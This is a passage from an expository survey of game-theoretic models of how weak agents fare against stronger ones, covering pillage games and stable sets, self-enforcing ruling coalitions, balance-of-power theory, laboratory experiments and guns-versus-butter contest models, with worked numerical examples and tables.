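- If both rivals have less than half, they can rob agent 3 together and end up with half each. Their combined power is at least 4, and agent 3's is at most 1.
- If one rival has exactly half and the other has less, the poorer rival can rob agent 3 alone and also end up with half.

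The core is therefore the unique stable set, and agent 3 has nothing in any of its allocations. This is true even if agent 3 starts with everything. Nothing deters its rivals from taking its wealth, because once they have half each, neither can attack the other. The result would be the same for any equal strength above $\tfrac12$.

The allocation $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ is stable when power is only wealth, but here agent 2 has power 2.25 against agent 3's 0.25.

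A small amount of strength makes agent 3 useful to the rivals. At $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, agent 2 has power 2.5, and agents 1 and 3 together have $2.5 + c$. If $c$ is positive, they can rob agent 2, so the equal split is no longer in the core.

Agent 3 still can't count on being well rewarded for its help. Suppose $c = 0.2$ and agent 1 has 0.6 of the wealth. Agent 1 then has power 2.6, the same as agents 2 and 3 combined. Agent 2 needs agent 3 to hold off agent 1, but is also much stronger than agent 3 and can take nearly all its wealth. The endless sequence appears again, with agent 3 now losing its wealth. No stable set exists when $0 < c \le 1$.

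If $c$ is greater than 1, two agents can overpower a rival who has all the wealth, because their power is $2 + c$ and the rival's is 3. The core is empty, and any two agents can rob the third at any allocation. If two allocations differ in a way that sets two agents against one, the two would win, so each pair of allocations in a stable set can differ only by a transfer from one agent to another. Kerber and colleagues prove that at most three allocations can all differ from each other in this way, and that the only such set that also dominates every other allocation consists of the three half-and-half splits.

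We must still check that no split dominates another. The difficult case is when agent 3 has half of the wealth and faces a rival with nothing. In a move from $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, agent 1 gains with power 2 and agent 3 loses with power $c + \tfrac12$. If $c$ is less than 1.5, agent 1 wins and no stable set exists. Agent 3 is then strong enough to help rob either rival but too weak to keep half of the wealth afterwards.

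From 1.5 to 2, agent 3 can defend its half, and the three splits are the unique stable set.

| Strength of agent 3 | Core | Stable set | Agent 3's share in the stable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0$ | $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ | Same as the core | 0 |
| $0 < c \le 1$ | $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ | None | No prediction |
| $1 < c < 1.5$ | Empty | None | No prediction |
| $1.5 \le c \le 2$ | Empty | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$, $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 0 or $\tfrac12$ |

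Agent 3 can have half at strength 1.5, where it is weaker than both rivals, just as it can at strength 2, so its prospects don't improve gradually with its strength. More generally, when the core is empty, the half-and-half splits are stable if the strongest agent's strength exceeds the weakest's by at most $\tfrac12$. Beyond that limit, no stable set exists, not even one that favours the strong.

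A strength of 1.5 is three quarters of each rival's, so the agent that does well here is not very weak. It may still be the one left out, and the theory doesn't give the probability of that.

### What it means that no stable set exists

When no stable set exists, the theory makes no prediction, so we can't conclude from it that the weakest agent is safe or that it will lose everything.

If there is no stable set, Jordan's theorem about farsighted agents implies that there is no consistent expectation either. Any belief the agents shared about where the robberies will end would be contradicted by their own behaviour. With two rivals and $c = 0.2$, suppose everyone expected agent 2 to stop when agent 3 had 0.01 left. Agent 2 would gain by leaving 0.005 instead. If everyone expected agent 2 to leave nothing, it would expect agent 1 to attack next, and would want to leave something.

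In practice the agents would stop somewhere, perhaps because taking the last of agent 3's wealth isn't worth the effort or because they settle on a customary amount. The model leaves out both of these factors, though either could determine how much agent 3 keeps.

When $0 < c \le 1$, the core contains only the tyrannies of the two rivals. Once one of them has everything, no coalition can take any of it back. No allocation in which agent 3 has wealth is secure in this way. So the lack of a stable set doesn't mean agent 3 is safe, even though the theory doesn't predict its ruin. If $c$ is between 1 and 1.5, the core is empty, and each allocation, including those where agent 3 has nothing, can be overturned by some coalition.

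Kerber and colleagues call the non-existence of stable sets "pervasive" in three-agent games. They prove that if all three agents have some strength and none has more than 1, a stable set exists only when all three strengths are exactly 1. In particular, no stable set exists when every agent has some strength but none has enough to match the total wealth with strength alone.

If strengths can be greater than 1 and all three are positive, stable sets exist in two further cases. When $v_1 > 1 + v_2 + v_3$, agent 1 takes everything. When the core is empty and $v_1 - v_3 \le \tfrac12$, two agents have half each. So if every agent has some strength, no stable allocation gives wealth to all three. All three can own wealth only if nobody has any strength, or if one agent has a strength of at least $\tfrac13$ but less than 1 and the others have none.

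Giving the weakest agent some strength never leads to an allocation where everyone has something. This is because, with linear power, its strength helps whichever ally it joins, and the stronger ally can keep almost all the benefit.

In these three-agent games, no stable set exists for large ranges of strength, which leaves nothing to test. This is a serious problem for a theory meant for empirical work. When a stable set does exist, it is unique and contains at most nine allocations, so the predictions are precise. Kerber and colleagues suggest adding production, changing the power function or using a different solution concept. They report that several versions of the uncovered set, a concept from voting theory, are never empty in these games, so they would always yield a prediction. If that prediction includes more allocations, though, it may be less precise about what the weak will keep.

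### When extra wealth adds less and less power

Changing the power function is the most fully developed of these suggestions. Kerber and colleagues propose

$$\pi(C, x) = \sum_{i \in C} \left(\sqrt{x_i} + v_i\right).$$

When agents have no intrinsic strength, this is the square-root rule, whose stable set includes the tyrannical allocations, the half-and-half splits, and $(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$.

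The square root changes what happens when one poor agent robs another. If power is linear in wealth, the combined power of agents 2 and 3 depends only on their total wealth, so agent 2 can take nearly everything from agent 3 without weakening their alliance against agent 1. With the square root, the alliance is most powerful, for a given total, when the two have equal amounts.

At $(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$, agent 1 is evenly matched with agents 2 and 3 together, with power of about 0.816 on each side. If agent 2 got half of agent 3's wealth, the allocation would be $(\tfrac23, \tfrac14, \tfrac1{12})$. The two poor agents would then have a combined power of only $0.5 + 0.289 = 0.789$, and agent 1 could take everything. Agent 2 therefore has a selfish reason to leave agent 3 with as much wealth as its own.

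The same effect can restore the stable set when agents have intrinsic strength. Rowat and Kerber study the square-root function with an equal strength $v$ between 0 and 1 for all three agents. With linear power none of these games has a stable set, but with the square root they all do. For $v = \tfrac13$, their formulas give the three tyrannical allocations and, approximately,

$$(0.832,\ 0.084,\ 0.084), \qquad (0.458,\ 0.458,\ 0.084)$$

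with all their permutations. Everyone has some wealth in six of the nine allocations. The poorest agent's share is only about a twelfth, but it is secure as long as the others expect any further robbery to lead to one of these allocations.

In these worked cases, agents differ in strength only because they differ in wealth. The cases show that diminishing returns can protect a poor agent, but not that diminishing returns protect an agent with much less intrinsic strength than the others.

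The square root does help weak agents defend their wealth as a group, whatever the stable set is. If $n$ agents with no strength share all the wealth equally, their combined power is 1 when power is linear, however many they are. With the square root it is $n \times \sqrt{1/n} = \sqrt n$. A hundred such agents have a combined power of 10, so they can hold off an agent with strength 5 and no wealth. If power were linear, that agent would take everything from them.

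The shape of the function can also weaken them. Suppose the power an agent gets from wealth is proportional to the square of that wealth, as it might be if only large fortunes can pay for effective weapons. The same hundred agents would then have a combined power of 0.01. The axioms for power functions allow all three shapes, so they don't determine which one applies in a given setting.

### Four allocations at which the weak can resist

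MacKenzie and colleagues construct a game in which three weak agents can sometimes hold all the wealth against a far stronger agent. Agent 0 has a strength of 10. Agents 1, 2 and 3 normally have a much lower strength, here set to 1 each. Even with all the wealth, their combined power is then only 4. But at four special allocations, if all three fight together, each agent's strength rises to 3. With all the wealth, their combined power is then $3 \times 3 + 1 = 10$, which matches agent 0's.

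One version of the game has these special allocations, in ninths of the total wealth:

| Allocation | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| $c$ | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| $d$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

At any other allocation, agent 0 can take everything it doesn't already have. Its tyranny is the only allocation in the core and therefore belongs to every stable set. It remains to determine which of the four special allocations can also be stable.

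The weak agents can still rob one another at these allocations, because they have their extra strength only when all three are on the same side. At $a$, for example, agents 1 and 3 can rob agent 2 and move to $c$, where both have more, so $c$ dominates $a$. Likewise, $b$ dominates $c$, $d$ dominates $b$, and $a$ dominates $d$, completing a cycle.

Neither $a$ nor $b$ dominates the other, because moving between them sets agent 2 against agent 3, and the one who would lose is the richer and more powerful. The same is true of $c$ and $d$. There are thus exactly two stable sets. Both contain agent 0's tyranny; one also contains $a$ and $b$, and the other $c$ and $d$. Agent 1 can keep a ninth of the wealth if the agents expect $a$ and $b$ to last, and four ninths if they expect $c$ and $d$ to last. The model does not determine which they will expect.

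This refuge is highly contrived. MacKenzie and colleagues built the game to disprove a conjecture that a pillage game can have at most one stable set, and they don't claim that real groups gain strength this way. Nothing in the game explains why the weak agents become three times as strong at these four allocations and nowhere else. With a strength of 10.01, agent 0 could take everything at those allocations as well.

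They also give a version that looks less arbitrary, in which the extra strength fades gradually as the allocation moves away from the nearest special one. The weak are no safer in this version, because they still match agent 0 only at exactly the four special allocations. If a thousandth of the total wealth passes from one weak agent to another, their combined power falls from 10 to 9.88, and agent 0 can take everything.

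Larger versions need even bigger jumps in strength. With one strong agent and the rest divided into groups of three, MacKenzie and colleagues obtain $2^{(n-1)/3}$ stable sets, where $n$ is the number of agents. This gives 1,024 stable sets for 31 agents. But the strong agent must be able to overpower all 30 weak agents together at ordinary allocations, while a group of three must be able to match it at the group's special allocations. If a weak agent's strength is 1 at ordinary allocations, it must be greater than 10 at the special ones.

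The construction also works with more than one strong agent. In another version, three agents have a strength of 10 each, and any two of them can normally take everything from the rest. If the three weak agents have a special strength of $\tfrac{19}{3}$ each, their combined power is 20, which matches that of two strong agents. Each stable set then contains the three half-and-half splits among the strong agents, along with either $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$.

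A more realistic refuge would have a cause and cover a range of allocations. For instance, people might fight harder together when each has a reasonable share to defend, and that effect wouldn't vanish if someone's share changed by a thousandth. If it made the weak stronger than agent 0 over a range of allocations, small losses wouldn't destroy their protection. But the effect would have to be very large, because without it the weak agents in this game have a combined strength of 4 against agent 0's 10, even when they hold all the wealth.

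## Ruling coalitions: why the strong may keep or drop a weak member

In some models of power, agents compete for a place in the group that divides the resources, and anyone outside it gets nothing. A weak agent keeps its place if some stronger member needs it to avoid being expelled next. If the strong members can deter one another without the weak agent, they drop it.

### Choosing a coalition that will last

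Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin set out the main model of this kind in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). It applies to groups such as a military junta, where no constitution protects the losers of a power struggle. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Unlike in pillage games, becoming richer doesn't make anyone more powerful.

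A coalition with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The losers get nothing and can't return. A coalition with more than half of the remaining power can then eliminate the other survivors. Once the eliminations stop, the remaining agents are the ruling coalition, and they divide a prize in proportion to their power.

Coalition members can't make binding promises to spare each other. A farsighted agent therefore wants to join only a self-enforcing coalition, one that will not later eliminate any of its own members. A single agent is self-enforcing. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are equally powerful, because otherwise the stronger eliminates the weaker.

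Acemoglu and colleagues give an algorithm for larger groups. Let $\pi(M)$ be the power of coalition $M$. For any group $S$, let $Q(S)$ be the set of smaller coalitions $M$ within $S$ that are self-enforcing and powerful enough to eliminate the rest:

$$\pi(M) > \pi(S \setminus M).$$

The ruling coalition is then

$$\varphi(S) = \text{the least powerful coalition in } Q(S) \cup \{S\}.$$

If $Q(S)$ is empty, no member is removed and $S$ is self-enforcing. $Q(S)$ depends only on coalitions smaller than $S$, so the definition isn't circular. One can start with single agents, then check pairs, then groups of three, and so on.

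The algorithm picks the least powerful coalition because an agent's share is its own power divided by the coalition's power. Each agent therefore prefers the least powerful coalition that includes it and will last. Any two coalitions with a majority have at least one member in common, and the agents who belong to both choose the less powerful one.

Suppose three agents have powers 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the total of 12, but any two can eliminate the third. The stronger member of any such pair would then eliminate the weaker, who foresees this and refuses to join the pair. All three therefore stay, with 25, 33 and 42 percent of the prize. The same fear of becoming the next victim protects the poorer agents at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ when wealth is power.

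If a fourth agent with power 0.1 joins, the original three can eliminate it without risk to themselves, because they are a self-enforcing coalition with nearly all the power. No other winning coalition would last. For example, the agents with 3, 4 and 0.1 could eliminate the one with 5, but the agent with 4 would then be more powerful than the other two combined.

By dropping the fourth agent, the three strong agents together gain less than 1 percent of the prize, and the share of the agent with power 3 rises only from 24.8 to 25 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that eliminating others has an arbitrarily small cost. A cost of 1 percent of the prize would make this elimination unprofitable.

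If the fourth agent has power 1.5 instead, it stays and the strongest agent is excluded. The agents with 1.5, 3 and 4 together have more power than the agent with 5, and none of them is more powerful than the other two combined. They are the least powerful coalition that can both win and last, so they form the ruling coalition, and the fourth agent gets about 18 percent of the prize. To be included, it needs power above 1, the difference between 4 and 3. Below that, it and the agent with 3 can't hold off the agent with 4 together, and it gets nothing.

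Whether a coalition lasts also depends on its size. Suppose all agents have nearly the same power, but no two coalitions are exactly equal. A pair breaks up, while a group of three lasts. Groups of four, five or six don't last, because some three members can always eliminate the others and then stay together. A group of seven lasts because three members are too few to win, and any larger part of the group would break up after winning. With eight agents, seven form the ruling coalition and drop the strongest of the eight, because that leaves the largest shares for the rest.

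### Two strong rivals and one weak agent

In the case with powers 5, 5 and 0.1, the two strong agents eliminate the weak one and split the prize equally. Neither can then eliminate the other, because neither has more than half of their combined power. The two rivals in the pillage game also eliminate a third agent with no intrinsic strength.

This result depends on an exact tie, which Acemoglu and colleagues exclude from their main analysis. A slight difference between the rivals changes it:

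| Powers | Ruling coalition | Weakest agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 0.1 | The two strong agents | 0 |
| 5.05, 5 and 0.1 | All three | About 1% |
| 5.2, 5 and 0.1 | The strongest agent alone | 0 |

In the second row, the agent with power 5 would lose to its rival, which has 5.05, if the two were alone. Adding the weak agent's 0.1 gives it 5.1, so it needs the weak agent to stay. In the third row, the weak agent has too little power to make up the difference, and the strongest agent eliminates both of the others.

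An agent with 1 percent of the total power can be indispensable, but only if the gap in power between its rivals is greater than zero and no more than its own power. If the rivals' power fluctuates, the weak agent's position could go from safe to hopeless even though its own power stays the same.

Even in the second row, the weak agent gets only 1 percent of the prize, although its ally would lose everything without it. The model fixes the division in advance, so the weak agent can't bargain for more. The fixed division also protects it from a risk in the pillage game, where a rival that needs a weak ally can still take nearly all the ally's wealth.

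### When winning adds to power

*Self-enforcing coalitions with power accumulation* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2017) models winners whose shares of the prize add to their power. If the winners divide the prize in proportion to power, their relative strengths don't change, so the same coalition lasts as when power is fixed. Equal shares can change which coalition lasts, because they narrow the relative gaps in power between members.

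Suppose four agents have powers 1, 1.5, 8 and 10.2. If power is fixed, all four stay. The strongest agent is slightly weaker than the other three together, who have 10.5, but it could rule alone if any of the three left.

Now suppose that the winners also share a prize of 3 equally in each round, which adds to their power. If the three strongest agents eliminate the weakest, their powers become 2.5, 9 and 11.2. The first two have a combined power of 11.5, enough to hold off the third. The three therefore don't need the weakest agent, and they eliminate it because they prefer a third of the prize each to a quarter. The agent with 1 loses its place because the prize makes the agent with 1.5 a strong enough ally without it.

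The outcome changes again if the losers survive and can join later coalitions. The strongest agent can then form a majority with any one of the others. Suppose its partner is the agent with 8. After one round the partner has 9.5 and the strongest agent has 11.7, while the two outsiders still have 2.5 between them. The strongest agent can't rule alone, because the other three have 12 in total. This remains true in later rounds because both partners gain the same amount each time. The outsiders' strength therefore protects the partner, though they get nothing for it. The partner could also be the weakest agent, which would then get half of every prize.

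### A jungle with coalitions

*Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) studies a society where weak agents can combine their strength, unlike in the jungle models with a fixed ranking of individuals. Nobody eliminates anyone, and agents care only about their rank. The social order is the division of the whole society into coalitions. Members of a more powerful coalition rank above members of a less powerful one, and within a coalition the stronger individual ranks higher. If agents chose goods in order of rank, this would be a jungle in which an agent's allies affect when it chooses.

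A group breaks away to form a new coalition only if all its members rise in rank and the move is durable. A move isn't durable if outsiders can respond with a durable move that leaves some member of the group ranked lower than before the group broke away. A social order is stable if no durable move exists.

Piccione and Razin illustrate this with seven agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, whose strengths are so similar that a larger coalition always beats a smaller one. One stable order has the coalitions $\{1,3,5,7\}$, $\{2,6\}$ and $\{4\}$. Agents 3, 5 and 7 could move up by dropping agent 1, but the others would retaliate:

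| Situation | Coalitions, strongest first | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {4} | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4 |
| Agents 3, 5 and 7 drop agent 1 | {3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {1}, {4} | 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4 |
| The others retaliate | {1, 2, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 7} | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7 |

Agent 7, the weakest, starts in fourth place, above the second-strongest agent. If it helped to drop agent 1, it would rise to third place and then fall to last.

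The top coalition needs agent 7, even though agent 7 is the weakest. Agents 1, 3 and 5 can beat agents 2, 4 and 6, because 1 is stronger than 2, 3 is stronger than 4, and 5 is stronger than 6. But they would be outnumbered four to three if agent 7 joined the other side.

The same reasoning applies to any number of agents. Piccione and Razin look for orders that are stable whichever groups are stronger, as long as the ranking of individuals stays the same and the power of groups satisfies a consistency condition. One such order places the odd-numbered agents in the top coalition, renumbers the rest, places the odd-numbered ones among them in the next coalition, and continues until nobody is left. The only other orders that qualify place the weakest remaining agent in a higher coalition than this rule would.

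With eight agents, the construction gives $\{1,3,5,7\}$, $\{2,6\}$, $\{4\}$ and $\{8\}$. The top coalition can beat all the others without agent 8, which ranks last. An order that puts agent 8 fifth, in the top coalition, is equally stable. The weakest agent is therefore guaranteed a place near the middle if the number of agents is odd, but not if it is even.

Piccione and Razin note that removing the lowest-ranked individual changes nothing for anyone else. Removing agent 1, however, causes an upheaval. With seven agents, the new order would be $\{2,4,6\}$, $\{3,7\}$ and $\{5\}$, so the old ruling coalition would fall from power. Removing agent 7, the weakest of the seven, would leave the others' positions unchanged, with the order $\{1,3,5\}$, $\{2,6\}$ and $\{4\}$. Agents 1, 3 and 5 keep agent 7 on their side to deny it to their rivals, and could do the same by eliminating it if the model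 allowed that.

Coalitions also change what the basic jungle model predicts for the strong. Piccione and Razin prove that a stable order can rank everyone by individual strength only if agent 1 is more powerful than all the others combined. Otherwise, agents 2 to 7 could unite and push agent 1 to the bottom. The ranking by strength in earlier jungle models therefore requires either that agents can't form coalitions or that one agent is stronger than all the others combined.

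### Giving up resources to survive

Theorists of international relations have similarly asked why strong states do not divide up weak ones. In balance-of-power models, as in the wealth-is-power game, resources are also military power, and a state or alliance with more than half of the resources can defeat everyone else.

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, shows how a state can survive an attack by two others. The victim directs its resources against one attacker and leaves the other unopposed. As the unopposed attacker gains resources and approaches half of the total, its ally has to change sides, because it would be defenceless against a state with more than half. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker gains resources and how long its ally takes to redirect its forces.

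The victim may be able to avoid most of these losses by handing over resources before the attack. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed this idea in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986). Suppose that three states have 120, 100 and 80 units, and states 1 and 2 threaten to divide the resources of state 3. State 3 gives 30 units to state 1, and the distribution becomes

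$$(150,\ 100,\ 50).$$

State 1 now has exactly half the total, and state 3 is safe for the same reason as a poor agent in Jordan's 2001 game. State 2 needs state 1's help to eliminate state 3, but any share of the loot would give state 1 a majority. State 3 has lost 30 units but keeps 50.

Wagner points out that the transfer saves state 3 only if state 2 has no chance to respond to it. If state 2 can make a counter-offer first, states 2 and 3 will prefer to join forces against state 1. State 3 may still survive, but through this alliance rather than the transfer.

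Niou and Ordeshook distinguish between essential and inessential states. A state is essential if it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose if any of its members left. An inessential state adds nothing that any coalition needs. In their theory, essential states can survive and inessential ones can't. The same amount of resources can make a state essential in one distribution and inessential in another:

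| Resources of the four states | Can the state with 10 units turn a losing coalition into a winning one? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 130, 100, 60 and 10 | No | Inessential |
| 145, 85, 60 and 10 | Yes, since 145 + 10 = 155 | Essential |

A winning coalition needs more than 150 units. In the first row, each of the three largest states has at most 130 and every pair of them has at least 160, so adding the smallest state's 10 units never changes whether a coalition wins. None of the three would reach 150 however they divided those 10 units. In the second row, the smallest state has no more resources than in the first, but the largest is only 5 units short of half the total. The smallest state can give it those 5 units and keep the other 5.

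The essential state is in a similar position to the weak agent in the ruling coalition with powers 5.05, 5 and 0.1. Each is protected because the strong are so evenly matched that its own small contribution can tip the balance. But being essential does not protect a state in every model. In the 2006 pillage game, state 2 could rob state 3 at $(150, 100, 50)$ while state 1 stood aside.

Conceding resources is also more dangerous when there are only two parties. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), by James Fearon, considers disputes over things, such as territory, that make their new owner stronger in later disputes. A series of concessions may end in a stable division, or it may eliminate the weaker state step by step. In the three-state example, state 1 has to stop at half because the other two states can combine their resources. With no third party, the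 weaker side must rely on something else to stop the demands, such as the cost of war.

Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can be stable even if one state's gain is always another's loss, and that in a well-defined sense three is the most stable number. He also finds that the ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. If states 1 and 2 could commit themselves to dividing state 3's resources and then leaving each other alone, neither would need state 3 as a safeguard. Similarly, two of the agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 would gain by eliminating the third if the stronger of the two could guarantee the other's safety.

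### Do people behave this way?

Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested the model of Acemoglu and colleagues on 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii. In each game, three players had powers of 20, 35 and 45 and competed for a pot of money, usually $5. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition, and the others voted on it. If a two-player coalition won the vote, the third player was eliminated, and the stronger remaining player could then propose to rule alone and take the whole pot.

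Any two players together had a majority, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker, as with powers 3, 4 and 5. The theory therefore predicts that all three players will stay in every game, earning $1, $1.75 and $2.25. Each student played 14 or 15 games, with new opponents and a new power each time. The first two games were unpaid practice.

In the early paid games, all three players stayed in only about 30 percent of the time. The share rose to about 40 percent from the ninth game onwards. In the first few games, one player ended up with the whole pot more than half the time.

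The main reason was that weak players often accepted offers they should have refused. Players with power 20 accepted about 40 percent of offers to join a pair with a stronger player. When a weak player accepted such an offer from the player with power 35, that player went on to take everything 70 percent of the time.

Stronger players took advantage of this. Those with 35 proposed a pair with the weakest player 73 percent of the time. This earned them $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 when they proposed that all three stay. The model's prediction depends on everyone knowing that the weak will refuse, and these players had good reason to expect that some would accept.

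The weak players made better decisions with experience. In later games, they rejected more pairs and more often proposed that all three stay. Jandoc and Juarez classify 29 percent of participants as short-sighted in the early games and 19 percent in the later ones.

Higher stakes may also have helped groups stay together. About 40 percent of groups kept all three players when the pot in the last game was $5 or $20, compared with 60 to 70 percent when it was $50. A comparison across sessions found no statistically significant difference, but there were only 11 sessions. A regression on individual games did find a significant effect of the $50 pot.

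Some strong players were more lenient than the theory predicts. In the later games, when a player with 45 had paired with the weakest player, the pair lasted about 60 percent of the time, although the stronger player could have taken the whole pot. Jandoc and Juarez can't say how much of this was due to fairness, a hope that others would return the favour, or error.

Another laboratory study, *Too Big to Prevail*, examines coalitions whose members can demand a new division of the prize after they have won. It predicts that being too strong can hurt a player, and its experimental results support this. A strong partner may promise a generous share but can take it back more easily than a weaker partner could.

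## Production and the cost of taking: when it pays to leave the weak something

Most jungle and pillage models divide a fixed total and assume that taking uses up no resources. If robbing a weak agent reduces output or uses up resources, a stronger agent may do better by leaving it something. How much the stronger agent leaves depends on what it can collect from the weak agent, what a fight would use up, and what it could do with the weak agent's assets itself.

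### Land that is also power

*Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (Jordan, 2009) studies cases where using resources efficiently would change who is powerful. For example, redistributing land may raise total output, but the old owners may then be too weak to make the new ones compensate them. If the old owners expect this, they block the redistribution.

Suppose there is one unit of land and an agent's power is the land it holds. Agent 1, who is strong enough to take all the land, can grow 1 unit of grain on it. Agent 2 could grow 3 units, but works only if it keeps half of what it grows. If agent 2 farmed all the land, each could have 1.5 units. But agent 2 would then have all the power and could keep the whole harvest, so agent 1 keeps slightly more than half of the land. Total output is about 2 units, of which agent 1 gets 1.25 and agent 2 gets 0.75.

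Now let agent 2's output per unit of land be $b$ instead of 3. Agent 1 gets about

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{b}{2}$$

if it leaves agent 2 nearly half of the land, and 1 if it takes everything. It therefore leaves agent 2 some land only if $b$ is greater than 2. An agent that is 50 percent more productive than its robber loses all its land, even though total output falls. More generally, if agent 2 has to keep a share $s$ of its harvest, it needs $b > 1/(1-s)$.

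Jordan finds that a stable set usually cannot support every efficient allocation. He therefore uses an extension of it, the legitimate set, and shows that for a large class of power functions this set can support them all. But this guarantees nothing to the weak, since an efficient allocation can give one agent the whole harvest.

### Expectations in place of law

In *Stability and efficiency in a model of production and pillage*, Chaturvedi (2021) shows how expectations can protect a productive arrangement that no law enforces. The agents share an asset they can't divide, and output is highest when they all own it, because only owners contribute labour. A powerful enough coalition can seize the asset, but then it loses the labour of those it excludes.

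Suppose three agents produce 12 units together and any two produce 11. They divide the output as $(5, 5, 2)$. Agent 3 adds only 1 unit but receives 2, so agents 1 and 2 could gain by excluding it and taking 5.5 each. Let a coalition's power be its members' wealth plus an intrinsic strength of 15 for each member. The two robbers succeed easily, but agents 2 and 3 can then turn on agent 1, since they have power 35.5 against 20.5:

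| Step | Owners | Division |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 2 and 3 | (5, 5, 2) |
| Agents 1 and 2 exclude agent 3 | 1 and 2 | (5.5, 5.5, 0) |
| Agents 2 and 3 exclude agent 1 | 2 and 3 | (1, 6.5, 3.5) |
| Agent 1 returns on worse terms | 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 7, 4) |

If agent 1 expects this sequence, it refuses to join the first robbery. Chaturvedi uses this kind of argument to show that a set of efficient arrangements is consistent in the sense defined by the economist Michael Chwe. A set is consistent if every departure from an arrangement in it might lead to another arrangement in the set that leaves someone who took part in the departure no better off than before.

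Agent 1 is not certain to lose out, because agent 2 could lose out instead, or the robbers could get away with it. The theory assumes that one bad possibility is enough to deter an agent, but a bolder agent 1 might take the chance.

Strength also affects how much the expectations guarantee. When each agent's intrinsic strength is large enough, the argument holds even for divisions that give some agents nothing. Chaturvedi also considers a power function that multiplies a coalition's size by its wealth. The arrangements supported under this function give every agent more than it could produce working alone with the asset, but that minimum is low for an agent that can produce little on its own.

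### Guns and butter

In another group of models, agents must use resources to gain power. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets out the standard version, in which two agents divide their resources between producing goods ("butter") and producing weapons ("guns").

Agent $i$ has resources $R_i$, such as labour and land, that nobody can take from it. It turns $G_i$ of them into guns and the rest into butter. All the butter goes into a common pool, and the winner of a contest takes the whole pool. Agent 1's chance of winning is

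$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m},$$

where $m$ measures how decisive an advantage in guns is. If agent 1 has twice as many guns as agent 2, it wins two times out of three when $m = 1$ and eight times out of nine when $m = 3$. As $m$ grows without limit, the function approaches the rule of the pillage game, by which the stronger side always wins.

Each agent chooses its guns to maximize its expected butter,

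$$p_i \,(R_1 + R_2 - G_1 - G_2),$$

taking the other's choice as given. An extra gun raises the agent's chance of winning but makes the pool smaller. Neither agent can remain unarmed in equilibrium, because if both had no guns, either could win for certain with a tiny number of them.

If the agents' resources are not too unequal, both produce the same number of guns:

$$G_1 = G_2 = \frac{m}{m+1} \cdot \frac{R_1 + R_2}{2}.$$

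Each then has an even chance of winning, even though one may have more resources. Jack Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into guns because it loses less by giving up production, since most of the butter in the pool comes from its rival.

### When one side is very weak

The agents stay equally armed only if the weaker one has more than $\tfrac{m}{m+2}$ of the stronger one's resources, which is a third when $m = 1$. Below that limit, the weaker agent puts all its resources into guns and still has fewer guns than the stronger one.

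This case is easy to solve for $m = 1$. Let total resources be 1 and let $r$ be the weaker side's share, with $r$ at most $\tfrac14$. The weaker side makes $r$ guns, and the stronger side's best response is $\sqrt r - r$ guns. There are then $\sqrt r$ guns in all, so the weaker side's chance of winning is $r/\sqrt r = \sqrt r$. Its expected income is

$$\sqrt r \,(1 - \sqrt r).$$

| Weaker side's resources | Its chance of winning | Total butter | Its expected income |
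|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The weaker side's share goes to zero as its resources do, but much more slowly. With 1 percent of the resources, it expects 0.09 units of butter, nine times what it could produce if property were secure. The stronger side could reduce that share by arming more heavily, but only by giving up some of its own butter.

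This result is sensitive to $m$. For a weaker side with 1 percent of the resources, the equilibrium is approximately:

| $m$ | Stronger side's guns | Weaker side's chance of winning | Weaker side's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 24% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 1.4% | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

When $m = 10$, the weaker side expects only about a fifth of what it could have produced in peace. The stronger side also spends less on guns than in the other cases, because a small lead is now enough.

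If $m = 1$ and each of the weaker side's guns is only 1 percent as effective as one of its rival's, the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected income is then slightly below the 0.01 it could have produced in peace.

I would not rely on these figures to predict how a very weak agent would fare. In the model, the weaker side can threaten the stronger side's entire output, and the stronger side can't seize the resources the weaker side uses to make guns. In a pillage game, the stronger side would take those resources first. It is also unclear which value of $m$ applies in practice. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these contest functions when they wrote their survey.

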